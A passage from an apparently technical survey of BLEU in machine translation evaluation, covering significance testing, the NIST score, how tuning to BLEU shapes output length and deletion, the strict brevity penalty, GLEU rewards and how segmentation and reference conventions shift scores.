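If a test-set score is the mean of sentence scores, a researcher can estimate its uncertainty from the variance of those scores. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) notes that this makes an ordinary t-test possible for COMET. BLEU is not a mean of sentence scores. A sign test, which counts the segments on which each system does better, also fails for BLEU because a better segment can lower the test-set score. The block test avoids the problem, but it reduces 500 sentences to 20 observations and tests the mean of the block scores instead of the published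 score.

Koehn (2004), in *Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation*, described a method that keeps the pooled calculation, called paired bootstrap resampling:

1. Translate the test set once with each system, and store the match counts and lengths for every segment.
2. Draw segments at random until there are as many as in the original test set, putting each one back after drawing it. Some segments will appear several times and others not at all. Both systems get the same draw.
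3. Add up the stored counts for the drawn segments and calculate each system's BLEU from the totals.
4. Repeat the draw, say 1,000 times, and count how often each system scores higher.

If one system scores higher in at least 95 per cent of the draws, Koehn concludes that it is better at the 95 per cent level. To get a confidence interval for one system's score, the researcher sorts its 1,000 scores and discards the highest 25 and lowest 25.

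The two-segment test set from the previous section is small enough to resample by hand. There are four equally likely draws: the short segment twice, the long segment twice, and one of each in either order. System A wins only when the short segment is drawn twice, so System B wins three of the four draws, or 75 per cent, and its lead of 0.14 in corpus BLEU is far from significant.

Koehn checked the method on 30,000 sentences from the proceedings of the European Parliament. To imitate competing systems that share the same references, he trained the same software to translate into English from different languages. The Spanish system scored 28.9 out of 100 on the full set. He then made 100 test sets of 300 sentences and calculated a 95 per cent interval from each, and 97 of the intervals contained 28.9.

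The paired test was similarly reliable. The Spanish system was 2.0 points better than the Danish one on the full set, and significantly better on 65 of the 100 small test sets. The Portuguese system was only 0.5 points better than the Danish one. Of the small test sets, 12 correctly showed it to be significantly better, one showed the Danish system to be significantly better, and 87 showed no significant difference. Even with 3,000 sentences, the test detected this difference only 30 per cent of the time.

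### Objections to the bootstrap

The method assumes that the test set resembles the text on which people will use the system. Koehn showed how easily this assumption can fail. When he took 300 sentences in a row, the Spanish system's scores ranged from 21 to 37, but when he spread the 300 across the whole collection, they ranged only from 27 to 31. Neighbouring sentences share a topic and style, so they are not independent observations. For this or a similar reason, *Doc2FRC* (2026), a paper on translating whole documents, drew documents instead of sentences, 10,000 times.

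Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, preferred approximate randomization, a test that does not need this assumption. In each round, a coin toss for each segment decides whether the two systems swap outputs, and the researcher then recalculates the difference in scores. The p-value is the share of rounds in which the recalculated difference is at least as large as the real one. Comparing one system with five nearly equivalent variants, they got p-values of 0.013 to 0.039 from the bootstrap and 0.025 to 0.079 from randomization. They took this as evidence that the bootstrap indicates differences that do not exist.

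Graham, Mathur and Baldwin (2014), in *Randomized Significance Tests in Machine Translation*, found that the comparison was flawed because the published bootstrap procedure counted differences in only one direction, while the randomization test counted both. Doubling the bootstrap p-values removes almost all of the discrepancy. In their own comparison of systems translating between English and Spanish, paired bootstrap, ordinary bootstrap and randomization gave identical results on BLEU differences. These results agreed with human ratings for 80 per cent of system pairs translating into English but only 62 per cent of those translating into Spanish, and no significance test can correct a metric that gives the worse system a higher score.

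Riezler and Maxwell's warning about repeated testing applies whichever test researchers use. Comparing every pair of 15 systems takes 105 tests. If all the systems were equally good and the tests independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 0.05 level would be 99.5 per cent.

Resampling also ignores the randomness in building a system. In *Better Hypothesis Testing for Statistical Machine Translation* (2011), Clark, Dyer and colleagues set the internal weights of two German-to-English systems 50 times each with a partly random procedure. The average scores differed by 0.2 points on the 0 to 100 scale. The p-value ranged from 0.003 to 0.95 depending on which pair of runs they compared, so they recommended at least three runs per system. In a blog post, *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a researcher compared two neural models that differed only in their random starting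 point, and one was significantly better under the paired bootstrap (p = 0.03).

Because BLEU pools its counts, one bad segment can change the score a lot, and resampling is a useful safeguard against this. In *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021) replaced the last sentence of a Japanese-to-English output with one token repeated 10,000 times. The extra tokens increased the denominators, and BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7, but a paired bootstrap test found no significant difference. The replaced sentence is missing from about 37 per cent of bootstrap samples. The two outputs are identical in those samples, so the original could not score higher in 95 per cent of all samples.

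Marie and colleagues also surveyed 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 and found that the share using any significance test peaked at 65 per cent in 2011 and dropped sharply after 2016. SacreBLEU now offers both the paired bootstrap and approximate randomization.

### The NIST score

Doddington's variant pools over segments as BLEU does. It calculates the weight of each matching n-gram from counts in the reference translations:

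weight of an n-gram = log2(count of its first n − 1 words / count of the whole n-gram)

If "Hong" occurs eight times in the references and "Kong" always follows it, the weight of "Hong Kong" is log2(8/8), or zero, because the second word adds no information. For a single word, the numerator is the total number of words in the references, so rare words get the most weight. For each n from 1 to 5, the program divides the total weight of the matches by the number of n-grams in the output. It adds the five results and multiplies the sum by the gentler length penalty described earlier, so the score can be well above 1.

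Zhang and colleagues broke down one system's NIST score of 7.19 and found that single words contributed 79 per cent of it, two-word sequences 17 per cent and five-word sequences 0.1 per cent. The IBM group had moved to logarithms to keep single words from dominating in this way. But Zhang and colleagues used two invented systems to show that BLEU can err the other way, by giving longer sequences too much weight. For sequences of one to four words, the first system had precisions of 1.00, 0.21, 0.11 and 0.06, and the second had 0.35, 0.32, 0.28 and 0.26. The geometric means are 0.19 and 0.30, so BLEU ranks the second system higher even though it gets only a third of the words right. The arithmetic means, 0.345 and 0.303, reverse the order.

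Doddington compared NIST and BLEU scores on translations from French, Spanish, Japanese and Chinese. In all four languages, NIST separated systems more consistently across documents and agreed better with ratings of adequacy. It agreed better with ratings of fluency only in Chinese. Across seven Chinese-to-English systems, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings for NIST and 0.38 for BLEU.

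The NIST score also picks up smaller differences, though this alone does not make it more accurate. When Riezler and Maxwell modified a system, its NIST score rose from 6.43 to 6.58, a highly significant gain, while its BLEU score fell from 0.301 to 0.298, a change that was not significant. They had no human ratings to show whether the translations had improved.

### Changing one component at a time

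In *BLEU Deconstructed*, Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) replaced or removed parts of BLEU and compared each version's scores with human rankings from the WMT competitions. For single sentences, they used 10,278 pairs of translations, add-one smoothing and Kendall's τ. For whole test sets, they used the 2008 systems in six translation directions and Spearman's ρ, a correlation between two rankings.

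| version | single sentences (τ) | whole test sets (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| standard BLEU | 0.212 | 0.796 |
| no clipping | 0.210 | 0.796 |
| arithmetic mean | 0.229 | 0.801 |
| n-grams of one and two words only | 0.230 | 0.799 |
| recall instead of precision | 0.194 | 0.788 |
| recall, arithmetic mean, no brevity penalty | 0.246 | 0.793 |

The choices matter for single sentences. Removing the brevity penalty from standard BLEU cut τ to 0.188. Recall needs no brevity penalty because it already falls when words are missing. The best version, at 0.273, was the share of the reference's words that the translation contained. Over whole test sets, the results range only from 0.788 to 0.801, and Song and colleagues considered them too close for firm conclusions. Chen and Cherry later found much the same with smoothing.

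Song and colleagues also tuned a German-to-English system on five of these versions and asked people to rank the outputs. Clipping again made almost no difference, apparently because the longer n-grams already penalise repeated words. The version with the arithmetic mean beat standard BLEU in 31 per cent of comparisons and lost in 27 per cent, a difference that is not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p < 0.07).

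## Systems tuned to raise the score

Developers also used BLEU to tune translation systems, choosing the internal settings that gave the highest score. Any difference between what BLEU measures and what makes a translation good then affects the translations the system produces.

### Tuning on a development set

A statistical translation system, the dominant kind until neural networks replaced it, scores each possible translation of a sentence by adding up numbers from several component models:

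total = λ_1 × h_1 + λ_2 × h_2 + … + λ_M × h_M

One component rates how well the phrases translate the source, another how natural the output reads, and another simply counts its words. The weights λ determine how much each component matters, and *Parameter Tuning* gives that name to the work of estimating them. In *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, Och (2003) proposed choosing the weights that give the best score on a development set, a small translated text kept apart from the training and test data. His method, known as MERT, has four steps:

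1. Translate every development sentence and keep a long list of candidate translations for each.
2. Vary one weight and hold the others still. Each candidate's total then changes along a straight line, so the top candidate for a sentence can change only where two lines cross.
3. Collect the crossing points of all sentences. Between two neighbouring points the whole output stays the same, and so does its BLEU score. Calculate that score from the pooled counts for every interval, and set the weight to a value in the best one.
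4. Do the same for the other weights, translate again with the new weights, and repeat until the scores stop rising.

Step 3 optimises corpus BLEU itself because the search runs over the combined errors of all sentences, as Macherey, Och and colleagues describe in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation* (2008).

The weight on the word count gives MERT direct control over length. Suppose the output has c words, slightly fewer than the reference length r. Adding one word raises the logarithm of the brevity penalty by about r/c². If the word matches nothing, it also lowers the average logarithm of the precisions by slightly more than 1/c. These changes nearly cancel when c is close to r, so a word with even a modest chance of a match is worth adding. Above r, the penalty stays at 1, and a word that matches nothing only lowers the score. Tuned output therefore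 settles near a length ratio c/r of 1. Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012), in *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, measured ratios between 0.997 and 1.005 after MERT on three development sets.

BLEU fixes this target only for the total. The system can distribute the words among the sentences in any way that raises the score.

### Newswire and weblogs

*Decomposability of Translation Metrics for Improved Evaluation and Efficient Algorithms* (Chiang, DeNeefe and colleagues, 2008) reports the consequences in Arabic-to-English translation. The test set mixed newswire with weblogs, which are much harder to translate. The researchers tuned three systems for maximum BLEU, one on newswire, one on weblogs and one on a mixture. They then translated the test set twice, once using the system tuned on each document's genre and once using the mixed system throughout.

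On the 0 to 100 scale, the genre-specific systems scored higher on newswire (51.1 to 47.9) and on weblogs (16.8 to 16.3), but lower on the two genres together (30.4 to 31.5).

Chiang and colleagues also reported length ratios, which determine the brevity penalties. Dividing each score by its penalty gives the geometric mean of the n-gram precisions.

| output | length ratio | brevity penalty | mean precision | BLEU |
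|---|---|---|---|---|
| newswire, genre-specific | 0.98 | 0.980 | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| newswire, mixed | 1.14 | 1.000 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| weblogs, genre-specific | 0.95 | 0.949 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
| weblogs, mixed | 0.87 | 0.861 | 18.9 | 16.3 |
| both, genre-specific | 0.96 | 0.959 | 31.7 | 30.4 |
| both, mixed | 0.97 | 0.970 | 32.5 | 31.5 |

The mixed system's newswire output was 14 per cent too long and its weblog output was 13 per cent too short. These errors largely cancelled out in its combined length ratio of 0.97.

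Part of the mixed system's advantage comes from precision. Pooled precision weights each genre by its share of the system's own output, and words in newswire, the easier genre, match far more often. Newswire must supply about 37 per cent of the reference length, since ratios of 1.14 and 0.87 average to 0.97 at that share. It therefore made up 43.5 per cent of the mixed system's output and only 37.7 per cent of the genre-specific output. Averaging the two genres' mean precisions with these weights gives 31.5 for the mixed system and 30.7 for the genre-specific ones. Both figures are about a point below the pooled precisions in the table, as expected from the concavity of the geometric mean, but the gap between them is the same 0.8. With the weights of the genre-specific output, the mixed system would average a little under 30, below the genre-specific systems.

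The other part comes from the brevity penalty. The mixed system's weblog translations, when scored alone, lose 14 per cent of their score for being too short. In the combined test set, the extra words in the newswire translations offset more than 60 per cent of the shortfall, and the penalty shrinks to 3 per cent. The brevity penalty accounts for roughly 30 per cent of the mixed system's lead and precision for the rest, though this split is uncertain because it is calculated from rounded ratios.

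Nobody designed the system to do this. In one of the group's data sets, human translators used 1.3 to 1.37 English words per Arabic word for newswire and 1.52 for weblogs. The mixed system averaged about 1.35, which is long for newswire and short for weblogs. A developer who knew the genres could exploit the effect by making translations longer in the easy genre and shorter in the hard one.

It is less certain that the genre-specific translations were better. Chiang and colleagues had no human ratings of them, and three other metrics, METEOR, GTM and MaxSim, scored the mixed system's newswire 1.3 to 2.8 points higher. Those metrics scored the genre-specific weblogs higher, and the mixed system higher overall, though by less than on newswire. Their overall score differences at least lay between their differences on the two genres, whereas BLEU's overall ranking of the systems contradicted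 its ranking on both.

### Two systems that each beat the other

The sign test requires a winner for each sentence, but BLEU isn't a reliable way to choose one. In 2005, Michael Collins and colleagues suggested replacing one sentence of the baseline system's output at a time with the other system's version. If the test-set BLEU goes up, the other system wins that sentence.

Chiang and colleagues applied this test to two versions of one system. The longer output had a length ratio of 1.02 and a BLEU score of 29.6, and the shorter had a ratio of 0.97 and a score of 29.3. Each version tested as significantly better than the other when the other was the baseline (p < 0.01).

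The brevity penalties explain the contradiction. The longer output has no penalty, so its precision equals its score, 29.6. Dividing out the shorter output's penalty of 0.970 gives a precision of 30.2. When a sentence from the shorter output replaces its counterpart in the longer one, the total stays above the reference length, so only precision affects the score, and the swap usually raises it. When a sentence from the longer output replaces its counterpart in the shorter one, the total moves closer to the reference length, and the weaker penalty raises the score more than the lost precision lowers it.

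Each swap starts from the full baseline, so each can use the same surplus of words. If all the swaps happened together, the surplus in the longer output would run out after about two fifths of them, and the rest would incur the brevity penalty. A system could in principle have a very low BLEU score because its output is short and still pass the sign test against a good baseline.

Organisers of China's 2008 translation evaluation found the same paradox. In *Introduction to China's CWMT2008 Machine Translation Evaluation*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues compared two systems that scored 0.2611 and 0.2532 on the 0 to 1 scale. By the sign test, each was again significantly better than the other. This held whether the brevity penalty used the shortest reference, as in NIST's tool, or the closest one, as in IBM's.

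### Deleting a tenth of the input

Translators sometimes have good reason to leave a word out. The Chinese particle *de*, for example, often has no English counterpart. Chiang and colleagues gave a Chinese-to-English system rules that let it skip any source word, and tuned the weight of these rules, along with the system's other weights, to raise BLEU. The system skipped 7.7 per cent of the test input, and its score rose significantly, from 39.3 to 40.1.

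Some of the omissions were sensible. The old system had turned part of the name of the Magsaysay prize into "wheat Georgia", and the new one dropped it. Other omissions lost the meaning, as when a sentence about urban construction becoming a hotspot for foreign investment in Qinghai lost both the construction and Qinghai. The number of matching n-grams rose at every length from one to four, so the gain came at least partly from more matches as well as from a smaller denominator.

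To separate these effects, the researchers restricted the system to either translating a whole sentence or deleting it. It could no longer drop an awkward word to make the rest of a sentence fluent, and because it translated each sentence independently, it could not move deleted content into another sentence. It still deleted 10.2 per cent of the development input and 8.6 per cent of the test input. Its score stayed at 37.7 on the development set and fell from 39.3 to 39.1 on the test set, which was not a significant fall.

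Deleting a sentence from the output removes its n-grams from the numerator and denominator of every n-gram precision, so the pooled precisions rise if the sentence matched the references poorly. The brevity penalty should offset this. If the output is exactly as long as the references, deleting a tenth of its words brings a penalty that cuts the score by 10.5 per cent. But output that is 11 per cent too long can lose a tenth of its words with almost no penalty.

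Scoring against the shortest of several references, as Chiang and colleagues did, makes such a surplus easy to build up. Zhao and colleagues showed this by submitting one of four human references as if it were a system's output. It scored 1. They then removed 10 per cent of its sentences, and under the shortest-reference rule it still scored 1, because most sentences in any one reference are longer than the shortest of the four. Under IBM's closest-reference rule, the shortened version scored 0.893.

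### Decomposability and the strict brevity penalty

Chiang and colleagues traced all three cases to BLEU's lack of sentence-level decomposability. A metric has this property if improving any sentence raises the test-set score and making any sentence worse lowers it. They noted that a weighted average of sentence scores has the property as long as the weights are the same for every system. Word error rate qualifies because it divides by the length of the reference, which no system can change, whereas BLEU's precisions divide by the length of the output, which varies between systems.

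They proposed a small repair. In the original brevity penalty, a sentence that runs over its reference adds its extra words to the total. The strict brevity penalty stops counting a sentence's words once it reaches the length of its reference. With c_i for the output length of segment i and r_i for its reference length,

strict BP = exp(1 − r / k), where r = r_1 + … + r_S and k = min(c_1, r_1) + … + min(c_S, r_S)

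A program computes k by taking the smaller of the output and reference lengths for each segment and adding up the results, so it cannot get k from the totals c and r alone. Since k cannot exceed r, the formula needs no separate case for long output.

In the earlier example, a system moved half of one sentence into the next, producing outputs of 10 and 30 tokens against references of 20 tokens each. The strict total is 10 + 20 = 30, so the penalty is exp(1 − 40/30) = 0.717 and the score drops from 0.729 to 0.522. The strict penalty also lowers the score for a harmless shift of a sentence boundary.

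In the sign-test case, the strict penalty changed the two scores from 29.6 and 29.3 to 28.0 and 27.8, and the test no longer found a significant difference in either direction. The short sentences in the longer version lacked about 5 per cent of the reference words, but the old penalty had missed this because the version's total length was 2 per cent above the reference length.

For the mixed genres, the researchers retuned all the systems to maximise strict BLEU, as they did for a second round of the deletion experiment. The genre-specific systems then scored higher on newswire (49.9 to 49.6), weblogs (15.7 to 15.3) and both together (29.5 to 29.3). These margins are small, and the combined margin is the smallest, though rounding could account for that.

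The deletion results were more mixed.

| tuned for | deletion allowed | test input deleted | BLEU | strict BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | none | 0% | 39.3 | 36.9 |
| BLEU | words | 7.7% | 40.1 | 37.1 |
| BLEU | whole sentences | 8.6% | 39.1 | 34.5 |
| strict BLEU | none | 0% | – | 37.1 |
| strict BLEU | words | 5.0% | – | 37.3 |
| strict BLEU | whole sentences | 0% | – | 37.5 |

Strict BLEU penalised sentence deletion heavily, and a system tuned for it stopped deleting sentences. It still deleted words, though the rate fell to 5 per cent of the input. The system's advantage remained significant on the development set but not on the test set. The strict penalty applies to whole sentences, so a system can still translate the easy parts of a sentence, skip the hard parts and make up the length with other words.

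Strict BLEU is still not decomposable, because its precisions remain pooled. For example, a test set could combine System B's 40-token segment from the two-segment test set with one of the two ten-word translations from the discussion of smoothing. The translation with matches of 8, 5, 2 and 0 has a sentence BLEU of 0, and the one with 4, 3, 2 and 1 has 0.263. Replacing the first with the second raises the sentence score but lowers the test-set score from 0.528 to 0.514. The strict penalty is 1 in both cases, because all the outputs are as long as their references.

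Chiang and colleagues also designed a metric that does decompose, the 4-gram recognition rate. It counts the matching n-grams of one to four words in an alignment that keeps the word order, subtracts one for each inserted word, and divides by the number of n-grams in the reference. The sentence-deleting system scored 17.1 on this metric, and the original system scored 18.7.

Both new metrics agreed better with human judges than BLEU did on systems translating into English in the 2007 WMT competition. The average rank correlation was 71.9 per cent for strict BLEU, 71.6 for the recognition rate and 67.1 for BLEU. The researchers then showed that such correlations are weak evidence of a metric's quality. When they changed the recognition rate to reward inserted words without limit, its correlation rose to 78.9 per cent. They attributed this to the small number of systems, and suggested adding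 deliberately bad ones with very long or very short output to such comparisons.

### What happened to the strict penalty

Both metrics were among the 39 in NIST's *MetricsMATR* (2008), a competition to find better metrics. Its organisers warned that systems tuned to a metric have the same failings as the metric.

China's evaluations adopted strict BLEU. In CWMT2008, strict BLEU lowered the scores of statistical systems more than those of rule-based systems, which apply rules written by linguists and had not been tuned for BLEU. The statistical system with the highest BLEU score in Chinese-to-English news wrote 21,524 words, while the four reference translations ranged from 25,222 to 27,731. Its score fell from 0.281 to 0.263 under strict BLEU. One rule-based system, which wrote 29,871 words, lost about 0.001.

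By 2013 strict BLEU was the main metric of the China Workshop on Machine Translation evaluation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2014), in *Review and Analysis of China Workshop on Machine Translation 2013 Evaluation*, gave its decomposability at the sentence level as the reason, and they used the sign test to compare systems on it. The strict penalty had removed the contradictions in the two known cases, but it does not make BLEU decomposable by sentence, because the swapped sentences still affect one another through the pooled precisions.

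### Tuning on sentence scores makes output short

MERT can handle only a small number of weights. As developers added hundreds or thousands of component scores, they turned to methods that learn from individual sentences, and these need a score for each sentence. One such method is pairwise ranking optimisation (PRO), published by Mark Hopkins and Jonathan May in 2011. For each development sentence, PRO samples 5,000 pairs of candidate translations, discards pairs whose sentence scores differ by 0.05 or less, and keeps the 50 pairs with the largest differences. It then adjusts the weights so that the system prefers the higher-scoring translation in each pair.

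PRO scores candidates with BLEU+1, which is sentence BLEU with add-one smoothing, here applied to single words as well. Users noticed that PRO's output was too short, and Nakov and colleagues investigated why. On the three Arabic-to-English development sets, PRO's length ratios were 0.981 for a news set with four references and 0.958 and 0.952 for two sets of transcribed talks with one reference.

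One cause is the smoothing. Adding a match implies an extra n-gram in the reference, so the reference should be one word longer, but BLEU+1 leaves the brevity penalty unchanged. The smoothing also helps short translations more than long ones. Suppose a reference has 20 words, and a system matches n-grams at the rates of the German output in SacreBLEU's documentation (54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 per cent). If the translation shrinks from 20 words to 18 at the same rates, the brevity penalty lowers BLEU by 10.5 per cent. In BLEU+1, the extra matches raise the shorter translation's precision by 2.3 per cent relative to the longer one's, so the net loss is 8.5 per cent.

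The other main cause is scoring each sentence alone. Extra words in one sentence then lower its precision without making up for a short sentence elsewhere, so every sentence tends to be a little too short, and the small shortfalls add up.

Nakov and colleagues tested several repairs:

- Unsmoothed BLEU: no added counts.
- Grounding: subtract from the smoothed precision the value it would have with no matches at all.
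- Longer reference: add one word to the reference length in the brevity penalty.
- Scaling: multiply the reference length by a correction taken from the length ratio in the previous round of tuning.
- Unclipped penalty: let the brevity penalty rise above 1, so that extra length earns a bonus.
- Corpus BLEU: score each candidate together with a running total of counts from other sentences.

The table gives the length ratio on each development set, then the test-set BLEU for the original PRO and how much each repair changes that score. The two sets of talks swap roles between the last two columns.

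| scoring in PRO | news | talks | talks, sets swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU+1 (original) | 0.981; 48.45 | 0.958; 26.34 | 0.952; 26.45 |
| unsmoothed BLEU | 0.987; +0.13 | 0.970; +0.12 | 0.953; +0.04 |
| grounding | 0.986; +0.17 | 0.975; +0.14 | 0.967; +0.30 |
| longer reference | 0.988; +0.20 | 0.987; +0.04 | 0.991; +0.65 |
| longer reference and grounding | 0.992; +0.34 | 0.996; −0.01 | 1.003; +0.62 |
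| scaling | 0.984; +0.05 | 0.975; +0.05 | 0.972; +0.30 |
| unclipped penalty | 0.992; +0.36 | 1.024; −0.71 | 1.033; −0.05 |
| corpus BLEU | 1.000; +0.14 | 1.000; −0.14 | 1.000; +0.29 |

Only corpus BLEU brought the length ratio to exactly 1 on all three development sets. It didn't always give the best test score, because the best length can differ between the development and test sets. In the middle column, the output tuned on corpus BLEU had a length ratio of 1.011 on the test set, so it was slightly too long. Nakov and colleagues recommended trying several repairs and keeping the one whose ratio on the development set is closest to 1.

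To check whether PRO itself caused the bias, they put BLEU+1 into MIRA, a tuning method that normally uses corpus BLEU with a running total. MIRA's length ratios dropped from 1.006, 1.002 and 0.998 to 0.986, 0.983 and 0.974. These ratios were still above PRO's, so some of the bias probably comes from how PRO selects its training pairs.

Each method did best on the kind of score it had maximised. On the first set of talks, which was the development data, PRO had the higher mean sentence BLEU (32.03 to MERT's 31.63) and MERT had the higher corpus BLEU (27.24 to PRO's 26.96). For each method's output, the mean sentence score was more than four points higher than the corpus score.

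In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, the same researchers (Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel, 2015) studied how the choice of development set affects output length. They compared the number of output words per source word with the number in the references. For MERT, the two had a correlation of 0.98, so its output matched the human translators' wordiness almost exactly. For PRO, the correlation was only 0.44, and output length also depended on the length of the tuning sentences. PRO's output was a little short after tuning on short sentences, where the added counts matter most, and too long after tuning on long ones.

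A developer can offset the bias toward short output by tuning on longer sentences. With one reference, PRO tuned on a full Arabic-to-English development set gave a test length ratio of 0.934 and a BLEU of 28.88. Tuning on only the longest half of the sentences gave 0.969 and 29.51. Adding a word to the reference length worked about as well, giving 0.962 and 29.43.

### Rewards for neural systems

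A neural system has no short list of weights for MERT to search. Its developers usually train it, without using BLEU, to give a high probability to each reference translation, one word at a time. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a second training stage that targets BLEU. The system generates translations of a training sentence, each translation receives a reward, and training adjusts the network to raise the expected reward.

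The reward has to be a score for one sentence, and Google's researchers replaced BLEU with a measure they called GLEU. It collects all n-grams of one to four words from the output and the reference into two pools, and takes the smaller of precision and recall:

GLEU = matching n-grams / the larger of the two n-gram totals

The ten-word translation with two wrong words matches 8 + 5 + 2 + 0 = 15 of 34 n-grams, so its GLEU is 0.441. GLEU pools all four n-gram lengths into one fraction, so having no matching 4-grams doesn't reduce the score to zero, and no smoothing is necessary. If the system deletes the two wrong words, it still has 15 matches, and precision rises to 15/26. Recall stays at 15/34, so GLEU does not change. Leaving out difficult words therefore doesn't raise the score, and leaving out matching words lowers it.

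The researchers found that GLEU correlated well with BLEU over a whole corpus, and that the second stage improved their results considerably. GLEU avoids the imbalance between smoothing and the brevity penalty that Nakov and colleagues found in BLEU+1, but it is still a sentence-level reward. A sentence longer than its reference gets a lower GLEU score even when the rest of the output is short and the extra words would raise corpus BLEU.

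Decoding, the stage at which a finished system picks its output, can raise the same problem. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system generates many candidates and picks the one with the highest expected score when the others serve as references. This also requires a sentence score, and Chiang and colleagues noted in 2008 that researchers often used BLEU with add-one smoothing for it. That smoothing does not account for the length trade-offs between sentences. With a metric such as COMET, whose test-set score is the mean of its segment scores, choosing the best-scoring translation for each sentence also maximizes the test-set score.

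## One translation, several scores: segment length, references and tokenisation

A BLEU score also depends on how the evaluator divides the test set into segments, how many references they use, how they measure reference length, and which program they use to split the text into tokens. Any of these choices can shift the score of the same translation by a point or more, which is as much as many new methods gain.

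### Where a segment ends

Suppose a 30-token output is as long as its reference and its only wrong words are at positions 5, 15 and 25. A scorer could treat it as three segments of 10 tokens or as one segment of 30.

| | three segments of 10 | one segment of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| unigrams | 27/30 = 0.900 | 27/30 = 0.900 |
| bigrams | 21/27 = 0.778 | 23/29 = 0.793 |
| trigrams | 15/24 = 0.625 | 19/28 = 0.679 |
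| 4-grams | 9/21 = 0.429 | 15/27 = 0.556 |
| BLEU | 0.658 | 0.720 |

BLEU counts only n-grams that lie within one segment, so each boundary removes one bigram, two trigrams and three 4-grams. The two boundaries here remove two bigrams, four trigrams and six 4-grams, all of which would have matched because each boundary falls in the middle of a run of nine correct words.

Joining segments can also lower the score. If the first word of each of the three sentences is wrong (positions 1, 11 and 21), the separate segments score 0.880 and the joined one 0.781. The first word of a segment belongs to only one 4-gram, while a word in the middle belongs to four. Joining the segments puts the second and third errors in the middle, so each makes four 4-grams wrong instead of one.

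Averaged over the ten possible positions of the wrong word, the precisions are 90, 80, 70 and 60 per cent with or without the boundaries. In a large test set with evenly spread errors, the boundaries alone should therefore change the score very little.

Segment length also determines how much each part of a test set counts. A segment of three or more tokens has three fewer 4-grams than tokens, so a test set of 25-token news sentences has 88 4-grams for every 100 tokens, and one of six-token subtitles has 50. A subtitle such as "Thank you." has three tokens, counting the full stop, so it does not affect the 4-gram precision.

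Suppose a film has 100 three-token subtitles, all translated correctly, and 100 ten-token subtitles with the fifth word wrong. Its BLEU is 0.682. If the system gets every word of the short subtitles wrong, the score falls to 0.569, but the 4-gram precision stays at 300/700 because three-token subtitles contain no 4-grams. If the scorer joins the correct short subtitles in pairs, the score rises from 0.682 to 0.729, although the words are the same.

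### Sentence-level and document-level BLEU

Researchers who work on translating whole documents often report both s-BLEU, which uses sentences as segments, and d-BLEU, which uses much longer stretches of text. Both pool their counts over the test set, so neither is an average of segment scores.

The length of those stretches varies. *Target-Side Augmentation for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2023) defines d-BLEU on whole documents, each treated as a single sequence of words. In *Non-Autoregressive Document-Level Machine Translation* (2023), the segments are pieces of up to 512 tokens. The difference is large for one widely used test set of TED talks. *G-Transformer for Document-level Machine Translation* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) counts about 2,300 sentences in it, which make up 123 pieces or 22 talks.

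Long segments usually raise the score because BLEU ignores the position of an n-gram within its segment. A word that is missing from one sentence's reference can match a word several sentences later. Two examples show how far this can go:

- A system moves the second half of one 20-token sentence to the start of the next. Scored by sentence, the output gets 0.729, as calculated earlier. Scored as one segment, it is identical to the reference and gets 1.
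- A system translates two 20-token sentences perfectly but in the wrong order. If they have no words in common, the output scores 0 by sentence and 0.960 as one segment.

Document scoring is fairer in the first case and much too lenient in the second.

The table gives s-BLEU and d-BLEU for the same English-to-German systems, on the 0 to 100 scale. Bao and colleagues built G-Transformer, which translates a document in one pass while tracking which sentence it is translating. *Learn To Remember* (2022) describes a system that carries a memory from one sentence to the next.

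| system | TED talks | news | European Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Transformer | 25.12 / 27.17 | 25.52 / 27.11 | 32.39 / 34.08 |
| G-Transformer, built on a pre-trained model | 28.06 / 30.03 | 30.34 / 31.71 | 32.74 / 34.31 |
| *Learn To Remember* | 25.62 / 29.47 | 25.73 / 27.78 | – |

Document scores are 1.4 to 3.9 points higher than sentence scores. By comparison, G-Transformer's gain in s-BLEU over a system that translates each sentence separately was 0.30 points on the talks, 0.33 on news and 1.02 on the parliamentary text. On the talks, the two research groups' systems differ by half a point when scored by sentence and 2.3 points when scored by document. The groups may have divided or processed the documents differently, so it isn't clear how much of the larger gap comes from the translations.

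Comparing one system's s-BLEU with another's d-BLEU can reverse their ranking. Bao and colleagues also tested two simpler systems built on the pre-trained model. On the talks, the system that translated sentence by sentence had an s-BLEU of 27.78, and the one that translated longer pieces had a d-BLEU of 28.29. The second looks better, but if the first gained as much from document scoring as G-Transformer did, its d-BLEU would be about 29.7. The same adjustment reverses the order on news but not on the parliamentary text.

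*Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2024) recommends against using BLEU for documents at all. One of its reasons is a translation that was mostly accurate but scored almost zero because it ended in a long run of one repeated token. If a 400-token translation scores 0.35 and the system then adds 4,000 copies of a wrong token, every denominator grows about elevenfold and the score falls to 0.03. This is a good argument against scoring one document by itself, but a weaker one against using d-BLEU for a whole test set, because the extra tokens would lower the pooled precisions just as much if the segments were sentences. d-BLEU is still in use, for example in *Doc2FRC* (2026).

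### The length of several references

When a segment has several references, the brevity penalty needs a single effective reference length. Chiang and colleagues described three conventions, which use the length of the reference closest in length to the translation (IBM's definition), the length of the shortest reference (NIST's tool), or the average reference length.

Suppose a segment has references of 12 and 17 tokens. The table gives the effective length and the brevity penalty for three possible outputs.

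| convention | output of 15 tokens | output of 14 tokens | copy of the 12-token reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| closest | 17; 0.875 | 12; 1 | 12; 1 |
| shortest | 12; 1 | 12; 1 | 12; 1 |
| average | 14.5; 1 | 14.5; 0.965 | 14.5; 0.812 |

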